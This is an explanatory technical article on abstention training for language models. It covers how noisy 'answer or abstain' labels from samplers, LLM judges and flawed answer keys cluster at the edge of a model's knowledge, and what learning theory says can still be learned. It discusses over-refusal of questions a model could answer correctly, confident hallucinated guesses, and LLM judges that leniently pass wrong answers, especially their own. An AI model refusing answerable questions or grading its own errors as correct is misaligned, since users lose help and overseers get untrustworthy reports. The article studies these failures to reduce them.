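# Training language models to abstain when label errors concentrate at the edge of their knowledge

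## What is an honesty label, and how can it be wrong?

Abstention training fine-tunes a language model to answer the questions it can answer correctly and decline the others, usually by saying "I don't know". Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Abstention training is meant to reduce hallucinations, which are fluent falsehoods about matters the model has not learned. Ordinary training does little to stop them. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) point out in *Honesty over Accuracy* that the usual reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, so a guess never scores worse than an abstention.

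An honesty label marks whether a model should answer a question or abstain, and a developer needs such labels to teach abstention. They come from a supervisor, which may be a person, an answer key, a second model that judges answers, or a procedure that samples several answers and measures how far they agree. Most labels in machine learning describe the world, such as whether a photograph shows a dog, but an honesty label describes a model. The right label for the same question can be "answer" for a large model and "I don't know" for a small one, so nobody can look it up. The supervisor has to infer it from the model's behaviour, and sometimes infers it wrongly.

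### The R-Tuning recipe

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple recipe that later work often uses as a baseline. A trained model answers each question in a set once, and a program compares each answer with a reference answer. For open questions, the program checks only whether the opening words of the output contain the reference answer, rather than requiring an exact match, because the wording of a model's output is hard to control. The reference answer serves as the training target unless the model's answer fails the check, in which case the program replaces the target with an admission of ignorance. The model is then fine-tuned on the whole set in the ordinary way.

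Zhang and colleagues treated this replacement scheme as a variant. In their main version, every question keeps its reference answer, and the program adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. This keeps the reference answers to the questions the model got wrong. The replacement scheme has nonetheless become a standard reading of R-Tuning, and *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that way.

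In one example from the original paper, the question is "What field does Lee Alvin DuBridge work in?" and the reference answer is physics. If the model replies "Music", as a conventionally fine-tuned model did in the paper, the reply doesn't match the reference answer, so "I don't know" becomes the target. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's weights to make "I don't know" more probable after this question and, if the training generalises, after other questions where the model lacks the answer to the same degree. If the model had replied "Physics", the target would have been "Physics", and fine-tuning would have strengthened the tendency to answer.

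On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with replacement answered 44% of the test questions from familiar domains and got 86% of those right. After conventional fine-tuning, the same model answered every question and got 64% right. Per hundred questions, the recipe therefore reduced wrong answers from about 36 to 6, but it also reduced right answers from 64 to 38. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful a wrong answer is, and the recipe has no parameter for that.

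### Labels and verdicts

R-Tuning gives the model a ready-made answer-or-abstain label: the supervisor settles in advance what the model should do, and the model learns to do it. Reinforced Hesitation, the method of Mohamadi and colleagues, leaves the choice to the model. During reinforcement learning the model either attempts a question or abstains, and the supervisor only returns a verdict, right or wrong, on any answer it gives. A right answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, where λ is a penalty that the developer picks. If η is the probability that the model's answer is right, then answering earns on average

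η − λ(1 − η) = (1 + λ)η − λ.

The expected reward for answering exceeds zero, the reward for abstaining, exactly when η is greater than λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 and 0.8 for a penalty of 4. On competition mathematics problems, Mohamadi and colleagues found that raising λ from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and increased abstentions from almost none to 34%.

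*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) starts with the desired threshold and uses the formula to set the penalty. The user writes a required accuracy p into the prompt, and training sets the penalty for a wrong answer at p/(1 − p) times the reward for a right one, which puts the threshold at p. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the paper's 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19% of questions at p = 0.1 and about 49% at p = 0.9. At the higher setting, about 81% of its answers were right, short of the 90% requested. The threshold formula describes a model that has perfectly learned how likely it is to be right, and real training only approaches that.

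Chance alone can make an answer-or-abstain label wrong, whereas a verdict is wrong only when the supervisor misjudges the answer, for instance because the answer key has a mistake. Suppose the model gets a question right three times in ten and λ = 1, so that it ought to abstain. Under the verdict scheme, a lucky guess earns a point, and the verdict that it was correct is true. Over many attempts, the seven penalties outweigh the three rewards and the model learns to abstain. Under R-Tuning, a lucky guess on the single labelling run fixes the target as "answer" for the rest of training.

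This distinction differs from the one between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, use reinforcement learning with what amounts to a ready-made label. They sample ten answers, group them by meaning, and reward the model for adding "sure" to an answer if at least five of the ten share its meaning and "unsure" otherwise. A separate reward for correct answers keeps the model from earning reward by consistently giving the same wrong answer.

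### Correctness probability and the knowledge boundary

Almost everything about honesty labels depends on the correctness probability η(x), the true probability that the model's answer to question x is right. For a fixed model and sampling method, it is the long-run share of right answers. No one observes it directly. Seven right answers in ten samples suggest η = 0.7, but questions with η = 0.5 and η = 0.85 would each also give exactly seven about one time in eight.

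*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) sorts questions into four grades on this basis. "Who founded Science of Mind?" is HighlyKnown, because the model's most probable answer is always right. "Where is Benedict located?" is Unknown, because the model never gives the right answer, even when sampled repeatedly. The two grades in between are MaybeKnown ("What is the capital of Toledo District?") and WeaklyKnown ("What kind of work does Scott McGrew do?"), where the model is right only some of the time. These two grades form the knowledge boundary, which is a band of questions rather than a sharp line, and is wide in some datasets.

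Inside the band, the right label depends on the threshold. A model should answer a question with η = 0.6 when λ is 1 and abstain when λ is 4. Many labelling schemes don't state a threshold. For example, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) marks a question "I know" if a sampled answer is right and "I don't know" if it is wrong. Such a scheme is naturally read as having a threshold of one half, because "I know" is the more frequent label above that point.

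### Three kinds of label noise

Once a threshold is set, every question has a right label, and its flip rate is the probability that it receives the wrong one. If the right label for the DuBridge question is "abstain", but the labelling procedure would yield "answer" in one run out of five, the question's flip rate is 0.2. Theories of label noise differ in what the flip rate can depend on. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) set out the three standard cases in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*.

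Under uniform noise, also called symmetric noise, every label is equally likely to be flipped. A storage fault that inverts one label in ten at random would produce it.

In class-conditional noise, the flip rate depends only on the true label. For example, suppose an answer checker never accepts a wrong answer but rejects 15% of right ones, whatever the question, because of stray typing errors. It would change 15% of true "answer" labels to "abstain" and leave all true "abstain" labels unchanged.

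Under instance-dependent noise, the chance that a label is flipped can vary from one example to the next. Islam and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 5 with increasing image noise. The specks gradually close the gaps in the digit until it looks like an 8, and the classifiers that supply the labels become likely to label it as one. A clean 5 has the same true label but not the same risk of being mislabeled. Honesty labels also have instance-dependent noise. A question that the model always gets right will almost always receive the right label, while one that it gets right half the time may receive either label.

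Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) formally defined boundary-consistent noise in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*. In this kind of noise, the flip rate is highest where the two true outcomes are about equally likely and falls as either outcome becomes more certain. They thought it a reasonable model of human annotation, in which people make the most mistakes on intrinsically hard items. Boundary-concentrated noise, the case that matters most here, is the corresponding pattern in honesty labels, with the flip rate highest near the knowledge boundary.

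Datasets with the same overall error rate can contain different kinds of noise. Suppose that 10% of honesty labels are wrong. If the noise is uniform, the error rate is 10% on every kind of question. But the overall rate is also 10% if the error rate is 2% on the four-fifths of questions that are clearly known or clearly unknown and 42% on the remaining fifth. The labels on those borderline questions are then little better than coin tosses.

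### What a wrong label teaches

A label can wrongly mark a question as unknown when the model knows the answer, or as known when the model only guessed. Asked "What does Jacobo Zabludovsky work as?", for which the reference answer is "journalist", a model that knows the answer might reply "television news anchor", fail the string comparison and receive the target "I don't know". Fine-tuning on that target teaches over-refusal, which is abstention on a question the model would have answered correctly. Asked "Where was Blaine Willenborg born?", for which the reference answer is Miami, a model that doesn't know might guess among large American cities and happen to pick Miami. The target stays "Miami", and fine-tuning teaches the model to state a guess as fact. An and colleagues blame both over-refusal and persistent hallucination on such labels, which they trace to lucky guesses and formatting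 failures. The two harms need not count equally; with λ = 4, for example, one confident error cancels four right answers.

An and Xu count the harms by comparing the model before and after abstention training. A question is "known" if the original model answered it correctly and "unknown" if it did not. Each test question then falls into one of five cells.

| | Trained model is right | Trained model is wrong | Trained model abstains |
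|---|---|---|---|
| Known question | N1 | N2 | N3 (over-refusal) |
| Unknown question | no cell | N4 (confident error) | N5 |

Three scores summarise the table. Each of the first two is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For helpfulness, precision is the share of attempted answers that are right, N1/(N1 + N2 + N4), and recall is the share of known questions that the trained model still answers correctly, N1/(N1 + N2 + N3). For abstention, precision is the share of abstentions that fall on unknown questions, N5/(N3 + N5), and recall is the share of unknown questions on which the model abstains, N5/(N4 + N5). These work out to

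helpfulness F1 = 2·N1 / (2·N1 + 2·N2 + N3 + N4)

abstention F1 = 2·N5 / (2·N5 + N3 + N4)

and the reliability score is the harmonic mean of the two.

Suppose a test has 60 known and 40 unknown questions, with N1 = 45, N2 = 5, N3 = 10, N4 = 12 and N5 = 28. Helpfulness F1 is 90/122, or 0.74, abstention F1 is 56/78, or 0.72, and reliability is 0.73. A model that abstained on every question would still get an abstention F1 of 0.57, but its helpfulness F1 and reliability would both be zero. An and colleagues got a similarly lopsided result when they applied R-Tuning to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard factual questions. Abstention F1 was 96.1 out of 100, helpfulness F1 was 14.6 and reliability was 25.4.

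These scores also depend on honesty labels, because each question is assigned to a row of the table by checking one answer from the original model. A lucky guess therefore puts a question in the "known" row of the test, just as it would in training. The table also has no cell for a question that the original model got wrong and the trained model gets right, although this will sometimes happen with borderline questions.

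### Supervisors weaker than the model

R-Tuning relies on an answer key. Questions that nobody has reliably answered have no key, and the supervisor may know less than the model whose answers it has to judge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) simulated this situation in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They fine-tune a small model on true labels and use it to label new examples. In the next step, called weak-to-strong training, they fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on those imperfect labels. They also fine-tune the large model on true labels to show how well it could have done. The student might learn to imitate its supervisor, including its mistakes, or it might do better if it already has the relevant ability and the labels draw it out. Burns and colleagues describe the mistakes in such labels as instance-dependent and much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

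Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Lang and colleagues had models judge whether proposed answers to science questions from SciQ were correct, which is also what a supervisor does when it returns a verdict. The supervisor, GPT-2, was right 64.7% of the time. The student, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, reached 77.9% when trained on GPT-2's labels and 93.4% when trained on true labels. With GPT-2's labels, it recovered 13.2 of the 28.7 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, a PGR of 0.46. A PGR of 1 means that the student did as well with flawed labels as with true ones, and 0 means that it did no better than its supervisor. PGR can also be negative. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, one of the training methods that Lang and colleagues compared left the student at 62.2%, below its supervisor's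 64.9%. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, also use PGR to grade training methods that AI agents devise.

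## Why do labelling errors gather near the edge of what the model knows?

To label a question, a supervisor looks at some of the model's answers and decides which are right. It estimates the correctness probability η poorly if it looks at too few answers, and its verdicts are wrong if its judge or answer key is faulty. Errors from small samples fall mostly on questions that are borderline for the model being trained. Wrong verdicts fall mostly on questions that are hard for the supervisor, which are not always the borderline ones.

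### Too few samples

Suppose a question counts as known when η is above one half, and the supervisor samples a single answer. The label is "answer" with probability η, so the flip rate is 1 − η for a known question and η for an unknown one. A question with η = 0.6 gets the wrong label 40% of the time, compared with 10% for one with η = 0.9. The flip rate approaches 50% as η approaches one half from either side. This boundary-concentrated noise arises even if every verdict is correct.

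Now suppose the supervisor draws ten independent answers and labels the question "answer" if at least five are right. A known question gets the wrong label only if four or fewer are right, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that:

flip rate = Σ C(10, k) · η^k · (1 − η)^(10 − k), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the ten answers are right. For η = 0.6 the five terms are 0.0001, 0.0016, 0.0106, 0.0425 and 0.1115, which add up to about 17%. For η = 0.9 the sum is about 0.015%. An unknown question gets the wrong label if five or more answers are right, so its sum runs from k = 5 to k = 10.

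| η | Right label | Flip rate, one sample | Flip rate, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | abstain | 10% | 0.16% |
| 0.3 | abstain | 30% | 15% |
| 0.4 | abstain | 40% | 37% |
| 0.6 | answer | 40% | 17% |
| 0.7 | answer | 30% | 4.7% |
| 0.9 | answer | 10% | 0.015% |

Ten samples produce fewer errors than one, but the remaining errors lie closer to the boundary. A question with η = 0.6 is four times as likely to get a wrong label as one with η = 0.9 when the label comes from one sample, and over a thousand times as likely when it comes from ten. With ten samples, the flip rates also differ on either side of the boundary, because a five-five tie counts as known. An odd number of samples removes this asymmetry. With eleven, the flip rate is about 25% at both η = 0.4 and η = 0.6.

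More sampling reduces the range of doubtful questions but never eliminates it. The number of samples needed for a given flip rate grows with the inverse square of the distance between η and the threshold. To reach a flip rate of 1%, a supervisor needs roughly 130 samples at η = 0.6 and roughly 13,500 at η = 0.51. Wrong labels do the least harm on questions near the threshold. With a penalty λ of 1, answering a question with η = 0.51 earns 0.02 points on average, so a model loses almost nothing by abstaining.

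A single sample does much worse when the threshold is high. With λ = 4, the right label at η = 0.6 is "abstain", but a single sample gives the wrong label, "answer", 60% of the time. Requiring at least eight right answers out of ten samples reduces this to about 17%, but at η = 0.75 the flip rate is still 53%.

### Lucky guesses and unreadable answers

The lucky guesses that An and colleagues blame for wrong labels are partly a result of the same sampling problem. A model that picks at random among four options has η = 0.25, so labelling from a single sample marks the question as known a quarter of the time. The five-out-of-ten rule reduces that rate to about 8%.

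However, extra samples help only if the guess varies. A model that always guesses Miami when it does not know an American's birthplace will give that answer in all ten samples. If the person was born in Miami, η is 1 by definition and the question counts as known, although the same guess will be wrong for someone born in Chicago. If a supervisor takes the model's single most probable answer, extra samples do not help with any question, because every repeat gives the same answer.

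Formatting failures can be common even when answers are simple. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, used fixed rules to extract final answers from 95,072 model outputs on questions with whole-number answers, and found one in only 74.1% of the outputs. A supervisor that counted the rest as wrong would reject any correct answers among them.

More complicated answers leave more room for mismatches. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine questions that strong models appeared to fail on six physics benchmarks. One problem was to find the tension in a rope tied around three balls, each of weight P, with a fourth resting on top. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6). The reference answer, √6·P/18, is equal to this, but the grading program gave no credit. Of the 56 apparent failures the physicists examined on the benchmark containing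 this problem, 40 were right answers that the grader had rejected.

Formatting failures also cause most of their label errors near the boundary, even though they depend on the form of the answer rather than on η. The checker described earlier, which rejects 15% of right answers, lowers the apparent success rate from 0.6 to 0.51 on a borderline question and from 0.9 to 0.765 on a well-known one. Under the five-out-of-ten rule, the flip rate rises from 17% to 35% on the borderline question, but only from 0.015% to 1.5% on the well-known one. The increase is larger on the borderline question because it has few right answers beyond the five required.

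### Judges that could not have answered the question

Developers often replace string matching with a language model that judges the answers. Such a judge can be very reliable when given the correct answer. In *KCSAT-ML*, a judging model with the correct answer agreed with the fixed rules 99.31% of the time in cases where those rules could find an answer. That judge only had to check whether two answers matched, whereas a judge without a reference has to work out whether the answer is right, which it may not be able to do on a hard question.

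*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters. Six language models answered 160 business and finance questions written by financial professionals and 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Three human annotators graded every answer. Five of the models then acted as judges and graded the same answers. Because the annotators had also graded each judge's own answers, Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions a judge could answer correctly from those it could not.

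The table gives agreement with the human annotators as Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | No reference, judge could answer | No reference, judge could not | Expert reference, judge could answer | Expert reference, judge could not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
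| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed less with the annotators on questions it could not answer, although for Yi the difference is within the margin of error. GPT-4o graded the same questions well when it had a correct expert answer to compare with, which suggests that they were not simply harder for anyone to grade. The results also exclude the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict, so they describe the less ambiguous cases.

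These errors tend to turn "I don't know" labels into "answer" labels, because model judges are often too lenient. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares language-model judges with experts on students' mathematics. In the cases it examines, the judges tended to be too generous when a solution followed a plausible path or reached the correct final answer. In two cases the judge named the student's key error and still gave too high a score. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges passed wrong answers more often when the answers were their own, which matters for any labelling scheme in which a model grades itself.

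A reference answer helps only if the judge uses it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and found that many judges disregarded the reference when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. The judge's own belief was often more accurate than the reference in that experiment, but the same tendency may lead a judge to overrule a correct reference, most likely where its own belief is false.

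### Human annotators and wrong answer keys

People's errors also depend on the item, though much early research on label noise assumed they didn't. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) tested that assumption on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Three paid workers labelled each of the 50,000 training images. Individual labels were wrong about 18% of the time, at least one of the three labels was wrong on 40.21% of images, and the majority vote was wrong on 9.03%.

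The errors were concentrated on some of the images. If every image had carried the same risk and the workers had erred independently, about 44% of images would have had at least one wrong label, and the majority vote would have been wrong on at most 8.3%. In fact, fewer images had a wrong label, and the majority vote was wrong more often. Part of the reason could be that some classes are harder than others, since workers often confused trucks with cars. Wei and colleagues tested whether class alone could explain the pattern and found that it could not.

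Expert questions are harder to label than photographs, and their answers take longer to check. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 questions that specialists wrote to challenge the best language models. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced it, reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. A rule like this lets errors through mainly on the questions that take longest to check. The organisers later offered rewards for reported errors and recruited students to solve a sample of the questions.

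In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam with domain experts. They accepted 668 questions as they stood, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some corrections changed only the worked solution, so they don't affect honesty labels. Where the final answer had a defect, it was usually wrong rather than incomplete or badly formatted. On the questions whose wording or answer the experts corrected, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and its calibration error, the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28. The model had often been marked wrong for answers that were confident and correct.

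The physicists working with Ansari and colleagues examined 98 physics questions, from the same exam, that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. They traced 86 of these failures to a flawed question or key, 4 to the grader and only 8 to the model. The 86 flawed questions make up 43% of the 202 physics questions in the test. The true share may be higher, because the physicists did not examine questions that the model sometimes got right. Ansari and colleagues also cite an earlier audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which estimated that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

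These shares are so high partly because the model is strong. Let e be the share of wrong keys and a the model's true accuracy, and suppose that the model never happens to match a wrong key. Wrong keys then account for

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

of its apparent failures. If a tenth of the keys are wrong, the fraction is 18% for a model with a true accuracy of 50% and 69% for one with 95%. As models improve, a fixed answer key becomes a worse source of "I don't know" labels, even though nothing in the key has changed.

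Even new, carefully written questions can have wrong labels. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. They first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong. When they checked with the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle mistakes in the original solutions, and in each case the corrected solution agreed with the model. Its final score was 49 out of 50. Honesty labels based on the original solutions would have trained the model to say "I don't know" to problems it had solved correctly.

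### The supervisor's limit and the student's limit

Sampling errors gather at the limit of the student's knowledge, where its η is close to the threshold, however good the supervisor is. Errors in judgements and answer keys gather at the limit of the supervisor's knowledge. When a small model learns from a well-checked textbook key, the supervisor's limit is far beyond the student's, so label errors near the student's limit come mainly from chance and formatting. More samples and better matching rules will reduce these errors.

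When the student is stronger than its supervisor, the order is reversed, and the supervisor reaches its limit first as questions get harder. The supervisor cannot judge some questions that the student answers reliably, and the student's own boundary lies beyond those. The supervisor therefore cannot judge any of the questions where the student most needs a good label. Its errors can be just as common on questions that the student knows well, where they do more harm. With λ = 1, a wrong "I don't know" loses 0.2 points on average at η = 0.6 and 0.9 points at η = 0.95. This account is an inference from the studies of judges and answer keys, which concern evaluation rather than abstention training.

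Errors beyond the supervisor's limit may also be systematic, meaning that the supervisor repeats the same mistake when it meets the question again. If a judge accepts a plausible but wrong answer four times out of five, a majority vote over five of its verdicts will accept that answer 94% of the time. Voting reduces mistakes that a judge makes less than half the time but increases more frequent ones. Krumdick and colleagues' study already used majority votes over five runs, and GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators was still only 0.16 on questions that it could not answer.

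Adding other judges is of limited help, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares specialised grading models with general language models. One specialised model made 84 errors with high confidence, and the median verdict of three language models repeated 73 of them. On a set of health questions, language models repeated another grader's errors 55.8% of the time, compared with 27.5% expected from independent judges. Some of these shared errors may actually be mistakes by the human raters whose scores were treated as correct, which would make every good judge look wrong at once. Human raters can also agree on a wrong answer, as all three workers did for about 0.5% of the images in Wei and colleagues' data.

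Relabelling by the same supervisor can thus make labels more consistent without making them more accurate. Information that the supervisor did not have can correct systematic errors. On questions GPT-4o could not answer, an expert's reference answer raised its agreement from 0.16 to 0.81. The physicists in Chandra and colleagues' study found their mistakes after a model's answers differed from their own.

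## What can still be learned from such labels in principle?

A model trained on honesty labels can learn, at best, how often questions of a given kind receive the label "answer". Whether that is enough to decide when to abstain depends on how the supervisor's errors are distributed. Learning theory has fairly exact results for the simplest version of the task, in which the model either answers or abstains and the threshold is one half.

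### From the true probability to the noisy one

Menon and colleagues begin with a formula for what errors do to the frequency of a label. Suppose a supervisor draws one answer to question x and judges it. The answer is right with probability η(x). The supervisor rejects a right answer with probability ρ₊(x) and accepts a wrong one with probability ρ₋(x). The question then receives the label "answer" with probability

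η̄(x) = (1 − ρ₊(x)) · η(x) + ρ₋(x) · (1 − η(x)).

The first term counts the right answers that the supervisor accepts, and the second counts the wrong answers that it accepts. If η is 0.7 and the supervisor rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones, η̄ is 0.63 + 0.09 = 0.72.

The flip rates in this formula cover only wrong verdicts, because η already includes the chance of sampling a right or wrong answer. With perfect verdicts, η̄ equals η. A label from a single sample is unreliable, but over many similar questions such labels occur with the right frequency.

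The theory requires ρ₊ + ρ₋ to be less than 1 for every question. If the rates sum to 1, the formula reduces to η̄ = ρ₋, and the label is equally likely whether or not the model knows the answer. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) uses the same condition and points out that agreement on average is not enough. A supervisor can be right about most questions and still give labels that carry no information about the hardest ones.

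### Equal errors in both directions

Now suppose that, on any given question, the supervisor is as likely to reject a right answer as to accept a wrong one, and call this shared flip rate f(x). The formula rearranges to

η̄(x) − ½ = (1 − 2f(x)) · (η(x) − ½).

As long as f(x) is below one half, the factor 1 − 2f(x) is positive, so η̄ lies on the same side of one half as η. For example, a question with η = 0.8 and a flip rate of 40% has η̄ = 0.56. Its labels are much more evenly split than the true outcomes, but most of them are still "answer". The rule that best predicts the noisy labels therefore also best predicts the true outcomes. This holds however the flip rate varies between questions, so noise concentrated at the boundary is no obstacle here.

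Real training never finds the best rule exactly, so Menon and colleagues also bound the regret, which is the extra error of a learned rule compared with the best possible one. For abstention with λ = 1, regret is the number of points that a wrong choice costs on average, such as 0.6 at η = 0.8 and 0.1 at η = 0.55. The bound is

true regret ≤ noisy regret / (1 − 2ρmax),

where ρmax is the largest flip rate of any question. A rule within 0.01 of the best on the noisy labels is within 0.05 of the best on true outcomes if no flip rate exceeds 40%, and within 0.5 if the largest is 49%. This is pessimistic for boundary-concentrated noise, because a handful of questions with flip rates near one half set the factor for all of them, and those are the questions where a wrong choice costs least. A second version of the bound depends partly on the average of 1/(1 − 2f) over all questions, which softens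 the effect of a few very noisy ones.

Only the threshold of one half has this protection. Any other threshold shifts by an amount that depends on each question's flip rate. Menon and colleagues show that, for the same reason, the guarantee doesn't extend to F-scores, which include An and Xu's helpfulness and abstention scores.

### When the ranking survives

A developer may want to score questions by how likely the model is to answer them correctly and choose a cut-off afterwards. The usual measure of such a score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model gets right has a higher score than a randomly chosen question it gets wrong.

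Even when label errors are equally likely in both directions, the labels can rank questions in the wrong order. Suppose the flip rate is half of η, so that the supervisor makes the most mistakes on the questions the model knows best. A question with η = 0.7 then has η̄ = 0.56, while one with η = 0.9 has η̄ = 0.54. Both values are still above one half, as they should be, but the better-known question now ranks lower. A supervisor weaker than its student could produce this pattern.

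Boundary-consistent noise rules it out. Formally, the flip rates depend only on a score that orders questions in the same way as η. Both rates must rise or stay level as η approaches one half from below, and fall or stay level above one half. The difference ρ₊ − ρ₋ must never grow as the score increases. If these conditions hold and ρ₊ + ρ₋ is always below 1, a question with a higher η also has a higher η̄. Menon and colleagues then bound the loss in AUC much as before. The factor is 1/(1 − 2ρmax) multiplied by a correction for the change in the overall share of "answer" labels. Here ρmax is now half the largest sum of the two flip rates.

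Lenient judges can violate the condition on the difference. Suppose a judge makes no mistakes on questions with η above one half. Below that point, it accepts every right answer but also half of the wrong ones. A question with η = 0.4 then receives the label "answer" with probability 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, while a question with η = 0.6 receives it with probability 0.6, so the harder question looks better known. If the judge instead rejects half of the right answers on the hard questions and accepts no wrong ones, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6, and their order is preserved. The studies of model judges mostly found leniency, which is the more damaging of the two errors.

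Menon and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits, with label flips concentrated near the line separating two classes. They used the Isotron, an algorithm that learns a linear score together with an increasing curve that turns scores into probabilities. With 30% of the labels flipped, it distinguished sixes from sevens with 95.7% accuracy on clean test labels. With about 45% flipped, it reached 80.9%, compared with 68.7% for a standard least-squares method. Before the flips, a straight line could perfectly separate the two classes, which makes this a much easier setting than the edge of a language model's knowledge.

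### How much signal is left

Consistency describes what happens with unlimited labels. To find out how many labels a given amount of noise costs, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, define the relative signal strength of a point. For two labels it is

(η̄(x) − ½) / (η(x) − ½),

or zero if this ratio is negative. It measures how far the noisy probability is from an even split, relative to the true probability. When errors are equally likely in both directions, the rearranged formula above shows that it is simply 1 − 2f(x).

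At a flip rate of 40%, the relative signal strength is 0.2. The question with η = 0.8 is 0.3 away from an even split, but its labels are only 0.06 away. The inverse-square rule for repeated sampling also applies here, so a fifth of the signal requires about 25 times as many labels.

| Flip rate | Relative signal strength | Labels needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1× |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6× |
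| 25% | 0.5 | 4× |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25× |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100× |
| 49% | 0.02 | 2,500× |
| 50% or more | 0 | no number is enough |

Once most of the labels at a point are wrong, the signal is zero, and more labels only make a learner more confident in the wrong choice. Sampling alone can cause this. The five-out-of-ten rule gives the wrong label more often than not when η is between about 0.45 and 0.5, though the harm there is at most a tenth of a point per question with λ = 1. The lenient judge does more harm because every question with η below one half then has η̄ of at least 0.5. Even a question that the model never gets right is labeled "answer" half the time.

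### Errors that no method can remove

Zhu and colleagues use relative signal strength to bound what any method can achieve. Let ε be the largest share of questions on which the signal may be κ or less, let n be the number of noisy labels, and let V measure how many different patterns the chosen kind of model can fit. For two labels, every learning method faces some problem on which its expected regret is at least

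ε/2 + (a constant) · (1/κ) · √(1/n).

The simplest possible method is to choose the rule that makes the fewest errors on the noisy labels, as if they were all correct. Its expected regret is never more than

ε + (a constant) · (1/κ) · √(V/n),

apart from logarithmic factors. The second term in each bound shrinks as labels accumulate, but the first does not. If the labels are misleading on a tenth of the questions, no method can guarantee fewer than 5 extra errors per hundred questions, however many labels it has, and ignoring the noise guarantees no more than 10.

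The proof of the lower bound uses a part of the data where the noisy label is always the same, whatever the truth. For example, a judge might accept every answer about medieval law, so the labels are identical whether or not the model's answers are correct. If the affected topic were known, a method could guess at random on that topic and be wrong half the time. A method that follows the labels might be wrong every time, which explains the factor of two between the bounds.

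The judge need not be so extreme. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, construct two situations that give exactly the same noisy labels. In one version of their example, a model gets a certain kind of question right two times in three, and the judge wrongly rejects a quarter of the right answers. In the other, the model is right only one time in three, and the judge wrongly accepts a quarter of the wrong answers. The label "answer" appears half the time in both:

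¾ × ⅔ = ½ and ⅓ + ¼ × ⅔ = ½.

With λ = 1, the model should answer in the first situation and abstain in the second, and the wrong choice loses a third of a point per question. No rule can get both situations right. In Im and Grigas's analysis, this ambiguity remains even when the data include questions whose true label is certain. Those questions show how often the supervisor errs on them, but its error rate on other questions may differ. A developer who audits a judge on easy questions faces the same problem.

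This doesn't contradict the result of Menon and colleagues, who assumed equal flip rates in both directions, because Im and Grigas allow the rates to differ. If ρ is an upper limit on ρ₊ + ρ₋, Im and Grigas prove that every method has an expected regret of at least ρ/16 in the worst case. Ignoring the noise gives a regret of at most 3ρ relative to the best rule of the chosen kind, plus a term that vanishes as the data grow. The bounds match in that both are proportional to the noise, but they differ by a factor of 48. The upper bound exceeds 1, and so guarantees nothing, once ρ is above a third.

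These results explain why ignoring the noise is nearly minimax optimal, meaning that no other method has a much better worst-case guarantee. A correction that raises the share of "answer" decisions helps if the judge was too strict and hurts if it was too lenient. Without evidence of which it was, following the majority of the labels is about as safe as any other method.

Boundary-concentrated noise often falls between these cases, with flip rates that approach one half near the boundary but don't pass it. Zhu and colleagues cover this with a smoother condition, in which the share of questions with a signal below κ shrinks as a power of κ. Training that ignores the noise then still approaches the best rule, though more slowly, except on questions where most labels are wrong. If the share of questions below κ shrinks in proportion to κ, halving the remaining error takes about 16 times as many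 labels, instead of 4 times.

### Verdicts during reinforcement learning

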